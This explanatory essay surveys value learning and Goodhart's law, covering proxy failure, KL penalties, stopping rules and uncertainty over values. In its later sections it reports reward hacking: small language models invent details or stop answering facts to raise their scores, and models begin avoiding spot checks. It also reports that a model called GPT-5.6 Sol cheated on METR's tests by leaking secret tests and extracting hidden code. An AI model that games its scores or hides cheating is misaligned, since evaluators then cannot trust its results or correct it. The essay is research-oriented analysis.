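# Learning values at several levels when no loss function can be trusted

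## Values, proxies and levels of learning

Value learning is an approach to building AI systems in which the system infers what to pursue from people's feedback or behaviour, instead of working towards a goal its designers wrote down. It is appealing because what people want is hard to write down as a goal. Most modern AI systems learn by optimisation, in which a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the system to improve a numerical score. The function that produces the score is called a loss function when lower numbers are better, and a reward, utility or value function when higher numbers are better, but apart from the sign these all play the same role. Somebody has to choose that function, and a computer cannot directly evaluate "what people want", so designers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as clicks for interest, exam marks for learning, or a rater's score for the quality of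 an answer.

A proxy can work well for years and then fail once something optimises it hard. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) open with the standard example, King Midas. He wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and when a genie grants the wish, he loses his food, water and daughter. Van Roy calls the king's mistake reward misspecification and the genie's exploitation of it reward hacking.

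A system that learned the king's values might have worked out that he would hate the result. But it would need a rule for learning values (what counts as evidence, and how much weight to give it), and designers can get that rule wrong too. They could have the system learn the rule, but it would need a further rule to do so, which could also be wrong. Abram Demski works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. His *Learning Normativity* (2020) proposed that a system should learn at all of these levels at once, and that its designers should not count on having the right function at any of them.

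### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The trouble with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the looser wording quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither wording explains why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

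Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest proxy values also selects for large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but a coach who expects the general trend to hold as strongly among the players picked this way will be predictably disappointed. Suppose the proxy is M = G + ε, where the goal G and the error ε are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance. The expected value of G, given that M equals m, is then m/2, so a candidate who scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average.

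Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect the most fundamental of the four, and unavoidable because every inexact measure produces it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the classification, denies that the effect is Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some merit, because in the sum above a higher score still means a better player on average, and the coach has only been too optimistic. But how serious the effect is depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that it is weak when the errors are normally distributed, but that when the errors are prone enough to extreme values, the very highest scores go with worse outcomes.

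Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to conditions where a previously observed relationship no longer holds. An engineer can correctly learn from measurements at ordinary heights how wind speed varies with height, and still go wrong by building ever higher, because the relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer (the lowest layer of air, where the ground affects the flow). This kind of failure is hard to foresee because the measurements near the ground were accurate.

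The third mechanism, causal Goodhart, is the confusion of correlation with cause. Umbrellas and rain go together, but carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) gives an example involving reward models, which learn to predict human scores and then stand in for the humans during training. If longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long, a reward model may pick up length as a sign of quality, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

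In adversarial Goodhart, another agent games the proxy. In the usual story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call the episode "supposed", and it is best treated as a parable. With AI, the adversary may be the system being trained. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in their experiments, because the models they used in 2022 were not powerful enough to carry out such a strategy, and they warned against extrapolating their results to models that were.

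According to *Embedded Agency*, the variants of Goodhart's law tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. A proxy that holds up under weak optimisation may therefore still fail under stronger optimisation.

### A summary-writing assistant at four levels

Suppose an assistant writes short summaries of news articles. Human raters score each summary, and training pushes the assistant towards higher scores. People want a good summary, and the score is the proxy. All four variants can occur here. A generous rater can inflate the score of a mediocre summary, and raters can mistake length for substance. Training can exaggerate a style that is pleasing in small doses until it becomes grotesque. A sufficiently capable assistant might also learn to write falsehoods that raters are unlikely to check.

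People could tell the assistant more than a score. What they tell it may concern quite different things, so it helps to number the levels.

| Level | What the system learns | Example of feedback to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What to do | This summary is bad. |
| 2 | How to value what it does | Accuracy matters more than brevity. |
| 3 | How to learn those values | Raters judge harshly before lunch, so their scores then should count for less. |
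| 4 | How to judge ways of learning | Do not adopt a rule for discounting scores merely because it flatters the system. |

The levels continue upward with no natural end. Level 1 feedback concerns one summary, without specifying what was wrong with it. Level 2 feedback applies to every summary the assistant writes, including summaries of articles no rater has seen.

Level 3 instead changes what the existing scores are evidence for. Suppose one rater gives a summary 2 out of 5 at 11:45 a.m., and another gives the same summary 4 out of 5 at 2 p.m. With equal weights, the average is 3. If the morning score counts for half, the average rises to about 3.3, and if it counts for nothing, the average is 4. The assistant then appears to be doing better, even though nobody has rated anything again.

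People need to give feedback at level 4 because a rule that discounts harsh scores will nearly always make the assistant look good, whether or not hunger contributed to the harshness. Taken far enough, such a rule would let the system blame every complaint on the rater's mood. A fair way to test for the effect of hunger would be to have the same raters score the same summaries before and after lunch, then compare the scores. The level 4 feedback permits a discount based on such a comparison and rules out one whose only merit is that it raises the average. Mistakes also matter more at higher levels. A mistake at level 1 spoils one lesson about one summary, while a mistake at level 3 can distort the meaning of thousands of scores.

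### Where Demski's agenda comes from

The lunch example closely follows Demski's remark that a system might learn that his feedback is worse right before lunch. The remark is part of a larger argument in which he arranges approaches to the problem in order of sophistication.

Designers can begin by specifying the values themselves, which fixes level 2 by hand. Demski expects this to fail, because nobody knows which values to specify and anything people can write down is open to Goodhart's law. The designers can instead have the system learn the values, which lets level 2 change. Level 3 is still fixed, because someone has to write the rule that turns scores and corrections into conclusions about values. For the summary assistant, the obvious rule is to take every score at face value, but then the assistant would treat the harsher scores given before lunch as accurate evidence of what people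 want. Demski also mentions worse outcomes, such as wireheading, in which a system takes control of its reward signal, and manipulation of the people who give feedback.

Next the designers have the system learn how to learn values. They no longer have to specify level 3, but they now have to write a loss function for level 4. Demski thinks each step back seems to gain something but also leaves a new specification problem.

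He proposes that the system learn at every level, rather than having a last level fixed by hand. Since people cannot teach infinitely many levels separately, a single learner would have to apply what it learns at each level to the others. His example of a rule of thumb that is a good starting point at nearly every level is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. He admits that learning at infinitely many levels may sound absurd.

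Demski's earlier post, *Stable Pointers to Value II*, classified ways of pointing a system at what people want. Ordinary reinforcement learners try to predict the reward they will get, which gives them a reason to tamper with whatever supplies it. An agent that judges its plans by its current utility function lacks that reason, but, as *Embedded Agency* points out, somebody must still specify the utility function or a way of learning it. The 2020 essay starts from this problem. It is now the first of ten posts in the series *Pointing at Normativity*, which Demski kept adding to for several years.

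He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". He prefers it to "values" because norms come from negotiation between people and need not amount to maximising anything. He also distinguishes it from imitation, since people often do things they do not endorse. The problem of levels applies to both values and norms, and a rater who puts accuracy before brevity could be expressing either.

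### Learning a language without a gold standard

Demski points to language learning as an example of how a system could learn when every score, rule and loss function may be wrong. Statisticians call a proxy a gold standard when they treat it as the truth for some limited purpose and judge other estimates against it. English has no gold standard. Children hear a great deal of speech, but some of it contains mistakes. Fluent speakers can usually, but not always, tell whether a sentence is right. Grammar books give rules that hold in typical cases, and linguists are still trying to work out the rules that speakers follow without being able to state them. Each of these sources is informative but wrong in places. Nearly everyone learns to talk anyway, and children are usually fluent before anyone teaches them explicit grammar.

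Demski draws two further points from the case. First, people recognise correct usage better than they produce it, so a speaker can hear a mistake in a sentence they have just spoken and repair it, in effect supplying their own training signal. Second, a learner can surpass its teachers in ways the teachers would recognise. For example, the raters of the summary assistant may be unable to write a flawless summary, but they could tell if the assistant began to produce summaries with fewer errors than theirs.

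There is evidence that children can misapply accurate corrections. The chapter *Theories of grammar and language acquisition* in a linguistics textbook reproduces an exchange that McNeill published in 1966. A child says "Nobody don't like me", and the mother supplies the correct sentence. The child repeats the original through eight rounds of correction. When finally told to listen carefully, the child says "Nobody don't likes me", applying the correction to the wrong word.

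This supports Demski in one respect, because the child presumably went on to learn English without making good use of the correction. But children must then bring something else to the task, and an AI system would need a substitute for it. Demski concedes a similar point when he writes that, in Bayesian terms, learning without a gold standard poses no special problem if the learner has the right prior (the beliefs it holds before it sees any evidence). The hard part is working out where that prior would come from.

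Jérémy Perret, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, who reviewed the essay in 2021, object to the example on other grounds. They argue that language as a whole has no single correct usage. Journalistic standards differ over how to treat facts, and the norms of fiction vary with the genre and even with the reader. On their account, a superhuman user of language would be better than humans at many separate tasks, each with its own norms, but no closer to any one ideal. One commenter on the essay wondered whether the trouble with rules was simply that languages change. Demski replied that even if English stopped changing today, people could still state only some of the rules, and would make mistakes in stating them.

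The reviewers seem right about language, and their point also applies to news summaries, since a good summary for a financial wire differs from a good one for a local paper. The learner therefore also has to learn which norms apply where, but it still has no gold standard. The larger limit of the example is that it concerns humans. It shows that this kind of learning can happen, but not whether a machine could do it or whether the result would be good enough. Demski treats the safety of a system that gets 99% of the way by learning from humans as a separate question.

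A system like the summary assistant raises three questions. The first is whether a fixed loss function can be safe if the proxy is good enough or the optimisation gentle enough, which would make the higher levels unnecessary. If it cannot, the second is whether adding levels helps or just moves the mistake to a place where fewer people will look for it. The third is whether people can supply the feedback that more levels would need. Raters can score thousands of summaries, but few of them could give useful feedback at level 4, and it is hard to imagine what feedback anyone would give at level 9.

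## When optimising a fixed loss function fails

A chess program that maximises its chance of winning pursues exactly what its designers want, and harder optimisation only makes it play better. Demski expects any value function people write down to fail because of Goodhart's law, which is therefore too strong as a claim about every possible loss function. For a goal that nobody can write down exactly, such as a good summary, the outcome depends on what kind of mistake the proxy makes and how hard the system optimises it.

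### When the proxy is the true value plus an error

The basketball example treated the proxy as the true value plus an independent error. If the true value and the error each follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), a summary that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and a higher score always means a higher expected true value. A noisier proxy only makes this gain smaller, because the expected true value is the score multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from the true value. If the error had three times the variance of the true value, a summary that scores 4 would have an expected true value of 1.

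The split is even because a bell curve makes one extreme value much rarer than two moderate ones together. A true value of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 4.

The result is different when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns. Suppose true values are still normally distributed, but the probability density of a large error falls only with the fourth power of its size. Then a score of 10 is over 16,000 times as likely to come from a true value of 0 and an error of 10 as from a true value of 5 and an error of 5. The highest-scoring summaries are ordinary ones with very large errors, so picking them gains almost no true value.

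El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several such combinations in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keeping the error independent of the true value. The table below includes power laws, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution.

| True value | Error | What harder selection does to the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps raising it |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Raises it, then makes no difference |
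| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Raises it, then lowers it to the average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps raising it, and the score becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Raises it for a long time, then becomes counterproductive |

The reversal in the third row happens even though the error is no more likely to favour bad options than good ones. A bad option needs a larger error than a good one to reach a high score, and with a power law, the larger the error an option needs, the further it is likely to overshoot. So the bad options that pass a high threshold tend to pass it by more, and raising the threshold again removes good options first. Eventually every option needs so large an error that its true value hardly matters, and selection is no better than picking at random.

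El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit from this. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more strictly than about the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These numbers don't apply to every proxy. In one of their own examples, where both the true value and the error follow power laws, the rule would set the limit at the top one in 256, but selection became harmful only at about one in four million.

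The assumption that the error is independent of the true value matters more. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has its thickest tail among the worst options. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value of the selected options falls without limit. Checking the error's mean and variance would not reveal the problem.

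They also simulate a recommendation system whose users come to like whatever it has shown them. The proxy underestimates how strongly this happens. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. But the algorithm with the best proxy score achieved only 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show how a proxy can be good on average and still be badly wrong about the option an optimiser picks.

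### Why a penalty for drifting may not help

Reward models make mistakes, so developers of language models usually add a safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a base model that already writes fluent text and train it to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model. They hope the penalty will keep the trained model producing the kinds of text that the reward model scores accurately.

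The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained model produces an output x with probability P(x), and the base model produces it with probability Q(x), the divergence is the sum over all outputs of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and large when the trained model often produces outputs that the base model almost never would.

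*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed. A model can copy the base model nearly all the time and very occasionally produce an output with an enormous error in its favour. Suppose an output of the base model has an error above t with probability 1/t³. If the trained model produces outputs with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred, it gains at least 10 points of average reward with a divergence of about 0.15. If it instead produces outputs with errors above a million one time in 100,000, it gains at least the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.0003. By going further into the tail, the model can make its average reward arbitrarily high while its divergence approaches zero. Users gain nothing, because almost every output is one the base model would have produced anyway.

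Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value have the opposite effect. As the designers relax the penalty, the true value rises, without limit if there is no limit to how good an output can be.

So it matters whether reward models' errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores two open reward models gave tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chat model. Apart from one ambiguous result, the scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. They also searched for strings of text with extremely high scores. The best one they found was so improbable under the base model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 from that model and gain less than 0.03 in reward. They could not search every string, and they tested only a small and a medium-sized model, but heavy tails probably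 don't explain why reward models failed in the earlier experiments of Gao and colleagues.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is dependence between error and true value. One of their examples shows that such dependence can cause failure even without heavy tails. Suppose true values follow the standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact for options with true values below −1 or above 1 but noisy for those in between. The error averages zero at every true value. But a very high score is far more likely to come from a middling option with a large positive error than from an excellent option, and the expected true value never rises above 1, however high the score.

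*Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that errors among the best outputs have by far the largest effect on the results of training. A proxy that is inaccurate on those outputs can look acceptable while the model stays close to its base, then do very badly as the model drifts further. Developers who test a proxy under gentle optimisation are therefore testing it mostly on outputs that won't matter later.

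### Features that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also leave out something people care about, even if it is exactly right about everything it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several features, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point increasing one feature means reducing another. The proxy rewards only some of the features, and the system keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

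The first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above that value, the system could still raise its score by reducing that feature, which the proxy doesn't penalise, and using the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy rewards.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no feature can fall below zero and that the platform starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement helps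 at first, and the total would reach its maximum of 20 with 5 units of each feature. But the proxy can still increase beyond that point, so the system keeps going until it has about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two. The total is then about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit. First, for any given standard, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible to achieve or worse than that standard (mathematically, the set of states that are both achievable and good enough is compact). Second, an omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes true utility below any given level.

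The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm in the actual world, where the omitted features may not be able to fall very far. Suppose utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A system that starts at x = y = 2 and maximises only x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, which raises utility from 4 to about 4.25. If it starts at x = y = 3, the same optimisation lowers utility from 6 to about 4.25. The condition holds in both cases, but only the second optimisation does harm.

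It is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail even when there is such a limit.

Neth offers two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every best achievable state. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and any achievable state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually does more harm than doing nothing.

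Actual Balance seems reasonable for many real proxies. If the summary assistant's raters never checked accuracy and it fell to its minimum, the summaries would be worse than today's, however pleasant they were to read. But the assumption is about one proxy and one starting point, so someone has to argue for it each time. Neth also concedes that the results hold only in the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins.

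Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The system could leave every feature the proxy omits as it is, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Or people could keep replacing the proxy as circumstances change, always choosing the features that currently matter most. The second remedy guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Neth objects that people use a proxy because some things are hard to measure, and both remedies require them to measure those things. He prefers a more modest strategy, in which people optimise the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, and look for a better one. They must still notice when things get worse, which is hard when the effects are delayed, and be able to switch the system off.

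### The geometry of Goodhart's law and a rule for stopping

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a system can sometimes stop optimising in time without observing the true reward. They study environments with a finite number of states and actions, and describe each policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later actions less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces.

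A reward function is a direction in this space, and the expected reward of a policy is how far its point lies in that direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction also increases the true reward. But the policy eventually reaches a face of the solid and cannot go any further that way. The route that raises the proxy fastest then runs along the face, and this new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward. If so, the true reward starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising. The same can happen at each further face, because the route changes direction again.

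To see how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones. In each, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at various distances from the true reward. They then trained policies with increasing amounts of optimisation. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In most cases, even fully optimising an imperfect proxy did not make the true reward fall. It's hard to know what this implies for real systems, because people choose proxies deliberately rather than at random, and real environments are far larger.

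The stopping rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward is at most φ + θ, so the true reward still increases as long as φ + θ is less than 90 degrees. The system cannot measure the true reward, but it can calculate φ from how much the proxy increases per unit of distance. This rate is proportional to the cosine of φ and is greatest when the policy moves straight along the proxy. The rule is therefore to stop when the rate falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, that is half the maximum rate.

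In the experiments this rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it protects against every possible true reward within the angle θ, including many that would have kept increasing. If the designers choose too small a θ, the guarantee no longer holds. They could estimate θ by asking experts to judge the true reward of some policies, but then the safety of the fixed proxy depends on information from outside it.

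In one common method, the system generates n answers and picks the one with the highest proxy score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the expected true reward changes direction at most once as n increases. Under those conditions, designers who can measure the true reward at a few values of n have only one peak to look for.

### How trained language models over-optimise

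Researchers cannot measure the true reward for language models either, so they optimise a model against one reward model and compare its scores with those of a second, held-out reward model that they treat as the gold standard. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls the gap between the two the degree of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 that this gap grows predictably with optimisation. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), performance also deteriorates in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the one before.

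Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the improvement in the proxy was real. They trained small Qwen and Llama models against small reward models from the same families, with a KL penalty, and used the average score of two larger reward models as the gold score. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the proxy had no matching gain in the gold score. But the gold score levelled off and barely fell. In one run it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for this, and in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty the gold score fell somewhat more.

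The models' behaviour shows that the levelling off is not reassuring. Wang and colleagues asked the models ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about studies, laws and companies that do not exist. The table gives each result before and after training.

| Model | Reward model | Proxy gain with no gold gain | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions not answered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
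|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 41% → 35% | 10% → 10% | 83% → 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 35% → 30% | 21% → 10% | 95% → 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 41% → 21% | 10% → 67% | 83% → 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 35% → 2% | 21% → 98% | 95% → 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, whether or not they were true, and the models trained against it invented more of them. Models trained against the Llama reward model, which favoured answers that looked diligent, mostly stopped answering factual questions and explained how to look the answer up instead. One of them went from answering about a third of the questions correctly to answering almost none, but its average gold score on general prompts stayed level and so did not show the decline.

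These models have between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the gold standard is a pair of reward models that also make errors. Even so, the experiment is direct evidence that a standard safeguard can stop the overall score from collapsing without keeping the model honest or useful.

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the proxy score with the gold score on a random sample of outputs and penalising the model when the proxy score had been much too high. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of outputs with a small penalty worked better than checking 2% with a large one. When they instead used a fixed rule to choose which outputs to check, they found slightly more outputs than expected just below the threshold for a check, a first sign that the models were learning to avoid it.

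### A test result that depended on how cheating counted

Evidence also comes from a much stronger model, though from testing rather than training. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

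METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

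| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Only the scoring rule differs between rows, yet the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. As with the harsh scores before lunch, the evaluators have the results but must still decide what they are evidence for.

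This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to show. METR's report doesn't establish that optimisation against a faulty score caused the cheating, and METR notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat. But given its findings, designers can no longer assume that a system won't exploit the flaws in their proxy.

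They also cannot simply train the system until they stop catching it cheating. Detected cheating is also a proxy, and a model can reduce it by hiding its cheating better. For this reason, METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and says it could become more worried if future models seemed much better behaved.

### Three claims about proxies

The slogan that no fixed loss function is safe combines three claims, and the evidence for them differs.

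One claim is that every proxy is imperfect. This is surely true in practice for goals such as good summaries or a healthy community, but it is false for goals that people can define exactly, such as winning at chess. None of the results above prove the claim, because they start by assuming an imperfect proxy and then show what happens when it is optimised.

Optimising an imperfect proxy hard enough does not always make things worse. With independent normal errors, more optimisation always helps, and in most of Karwowski and colleagues' cases the true reward never fell. Enough optimisation does make things worse under further conditions, for example when the errors are largest among bad options, or when the proxy omits something important that competes for the same resources. A designer who cannot measure the true value will usually struggle to tell whether those conditions hold.

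The evidence so far is mixed on the last claim, that realistic optimisation reaches the point of failure. A KL penalty kept the average gold score of small models from collapsing, but some of those models became nearly useless for factual questions. A much more capable model found loopholes in a test whose designers had tried to make it secure. Nobody has shown that every practical use of a fixed proxy fails, and many such uses are probably harmless.

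A fixed loss function can therefore be safe enough, but designers cannot establish this from the function alone. They need to know how its errors are distributed, how far it is from the true reward, or whether outcomes have started to get worse. All of this is information about what people want, and a system with a fixed loss function cannot use new information of this kind.

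## Whether uncertainty about values removes the problem

A system can use new information about what people want if its designers give it many possible value functions instead of one. It assigns each function a probability and chooses the option with the highest expected value, which is the probability-weighted average of the values the functions give that option. The summary assistant might start by assigning a 60% probability to the hypothesis that readers care most about accuracy and 40% to the hypothesis that they care most about brevity. As scores come in, it uses Bayesian learning to raise the probability of whichever hypothesis predicted them better.

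Stuart Armstrong, another AI alignment researcher, argued in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) that such a system can avoid Goodhart failure if it accounts for everything its designers know and are unsure about. In his reply, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski withdrew even his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart, the mildest of the four variants.

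### The optimizer's curse and its statistical remedy

Regressional Goodhart is the easiest variant for Armstrong's side to handle, because statisticians have a remedy for a very similar problem. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three investments are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst estimates their values with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so the chosen investment will fall short of its estimate by that much on average. With 30 investments, the gap is about 2. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some of their simulated figures but kept the finding that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

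Let V(a) be the true value of an option a, and let U(a) be an estimate that is right on average for each option. Let a* be the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, and let b be the option with the highest true value. Then U(a*) is at least as high as U(b). On average U(b) equals V(b), which is at least as high as V(a*). So the average estimate for the chosen option is at least its average true value, and it is strictly higher if errors sometimes change which option ranks first.

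The remedy is to calculate the expected true value of each option given all the estimates, E[V(a) | U], and choose the option with the highest result. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it usually pulls high estimates down towards what was plausible beforehand. Smith and Winkler describe it as disciplined skepticism. The estimates determine which option the system chooses, so the expected true value of that option, given those estimates, is the number the system calculated for it, and so the average disappointment over all possible estimates is zero.

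Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an overly optimistic valuation, not a bad decision. If every estimate is equally noisy and the options looked equally good beforehand, shrinkage lowers the highest estimates without changing their order. But it can change the decision when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The other nine are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each of these labels is the true number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die.

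The box labelled 50 is a better choice than the box labelled 60. The dice alone would produce about 93% of the variance among the nine noisy labels, so those nine boxes probably hold similar numbers of coins. Adjusting for this shrinks the estimate for the box labelled 60 to about 49.4, close to the group's average of 48.6. In fact, each of the nine noisy boxes held 45 coins.

In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) developed a shrinkage method at Meta for A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly assigned users. These tests tend to overestimate the benefits of changes that look good enough to launch, and the method corrects the estimates using a prior based on data.

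Some writers on AI alignment conclude that statisticians solved this form of Goodhart's law decades ago. In their view, a system should shrink its estimates and also lower its ratings of options whose value is uncertain. One rule of thumb is to subtract five standard deviations from the estimated reward. The system would then have a reason to investigate a strange plan cautiously before trying it.

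They are right about the boxes, but the proof that shrinkage removes disappointment assumes that the system averages over the actual distribution of true values and errors. If the system has only an estimate of that distribution, its result is another proxy, and choosing the option with the highest result again favours options with large errors. The spread of two dice can be calculated, and a company can estimate the noise in an A/B test from the number of users, but nobody has comparable figures for how wrong raters are about kinds of summary they have never seen. Subtracting five standard deviations doesn't help much if the system has badly underestimated the standard deviation.

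### Armstrong's case for maximising expected value

Armstrong's argument goes further than shrinkage, because he wants the system to be uncertain about what people value as well as how much of it they will get. He begins from a difference between employees and machines. If a company's owner pays a manager by the share price, describing the real goal in more detail may only give the manager more ways to cheat. An AI system, in his account, has no separate goal of its own, so its designers can write their doubts into the goal itself. (This assumes that training produces a system that pursues the goal its designers chose.)

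The model in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* has 1,005 variables that people might care about. The system knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 units, and spending x units on a variable raises it from 0 to √x, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

If the designers tell the system to maximise the average of the five known variables, it spends 200 units on each and nothing on the rest. If they tell it to maximise the expected average of all 105 variables that matter, it also spends something on each of the 1,000 candidates, since each has a one-in-ten chance of mattering. The results below are for the simplest version of the model, in which every variable is equally hard to raise.

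| What the system maximises | Each of the five known variables | Each of the 1,000 candidates | True average over the 105 that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the known five | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Expected average of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 1.17 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Including the uncertainty raises the true average by almost three quarters, although the system has learned nothing about which candidates matter. The average is still below the roughly 3.1 that a system given the right 105 would achieve, because this system spends 600 of its 1,000 units on variables nobody cares about.

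The bottom row of the table is for designers who believe that human values are fragile, meaning that losing any one thing people care about could ruin the whole. Armstrong tests this by making some candidate variables take 40 times as many resources to raise. A system that maximises the expected average leaves these variables barely above zero. But there are 40 of them, so the chance that people care about at least one is almost 99%, and a system that maximises the expected minimum raises them along with everything else. Armstrong considers the second result much closer to what people would want. Both systems maximise expected value, but they behave differently because their designers gave them different assumptions about how values combine.

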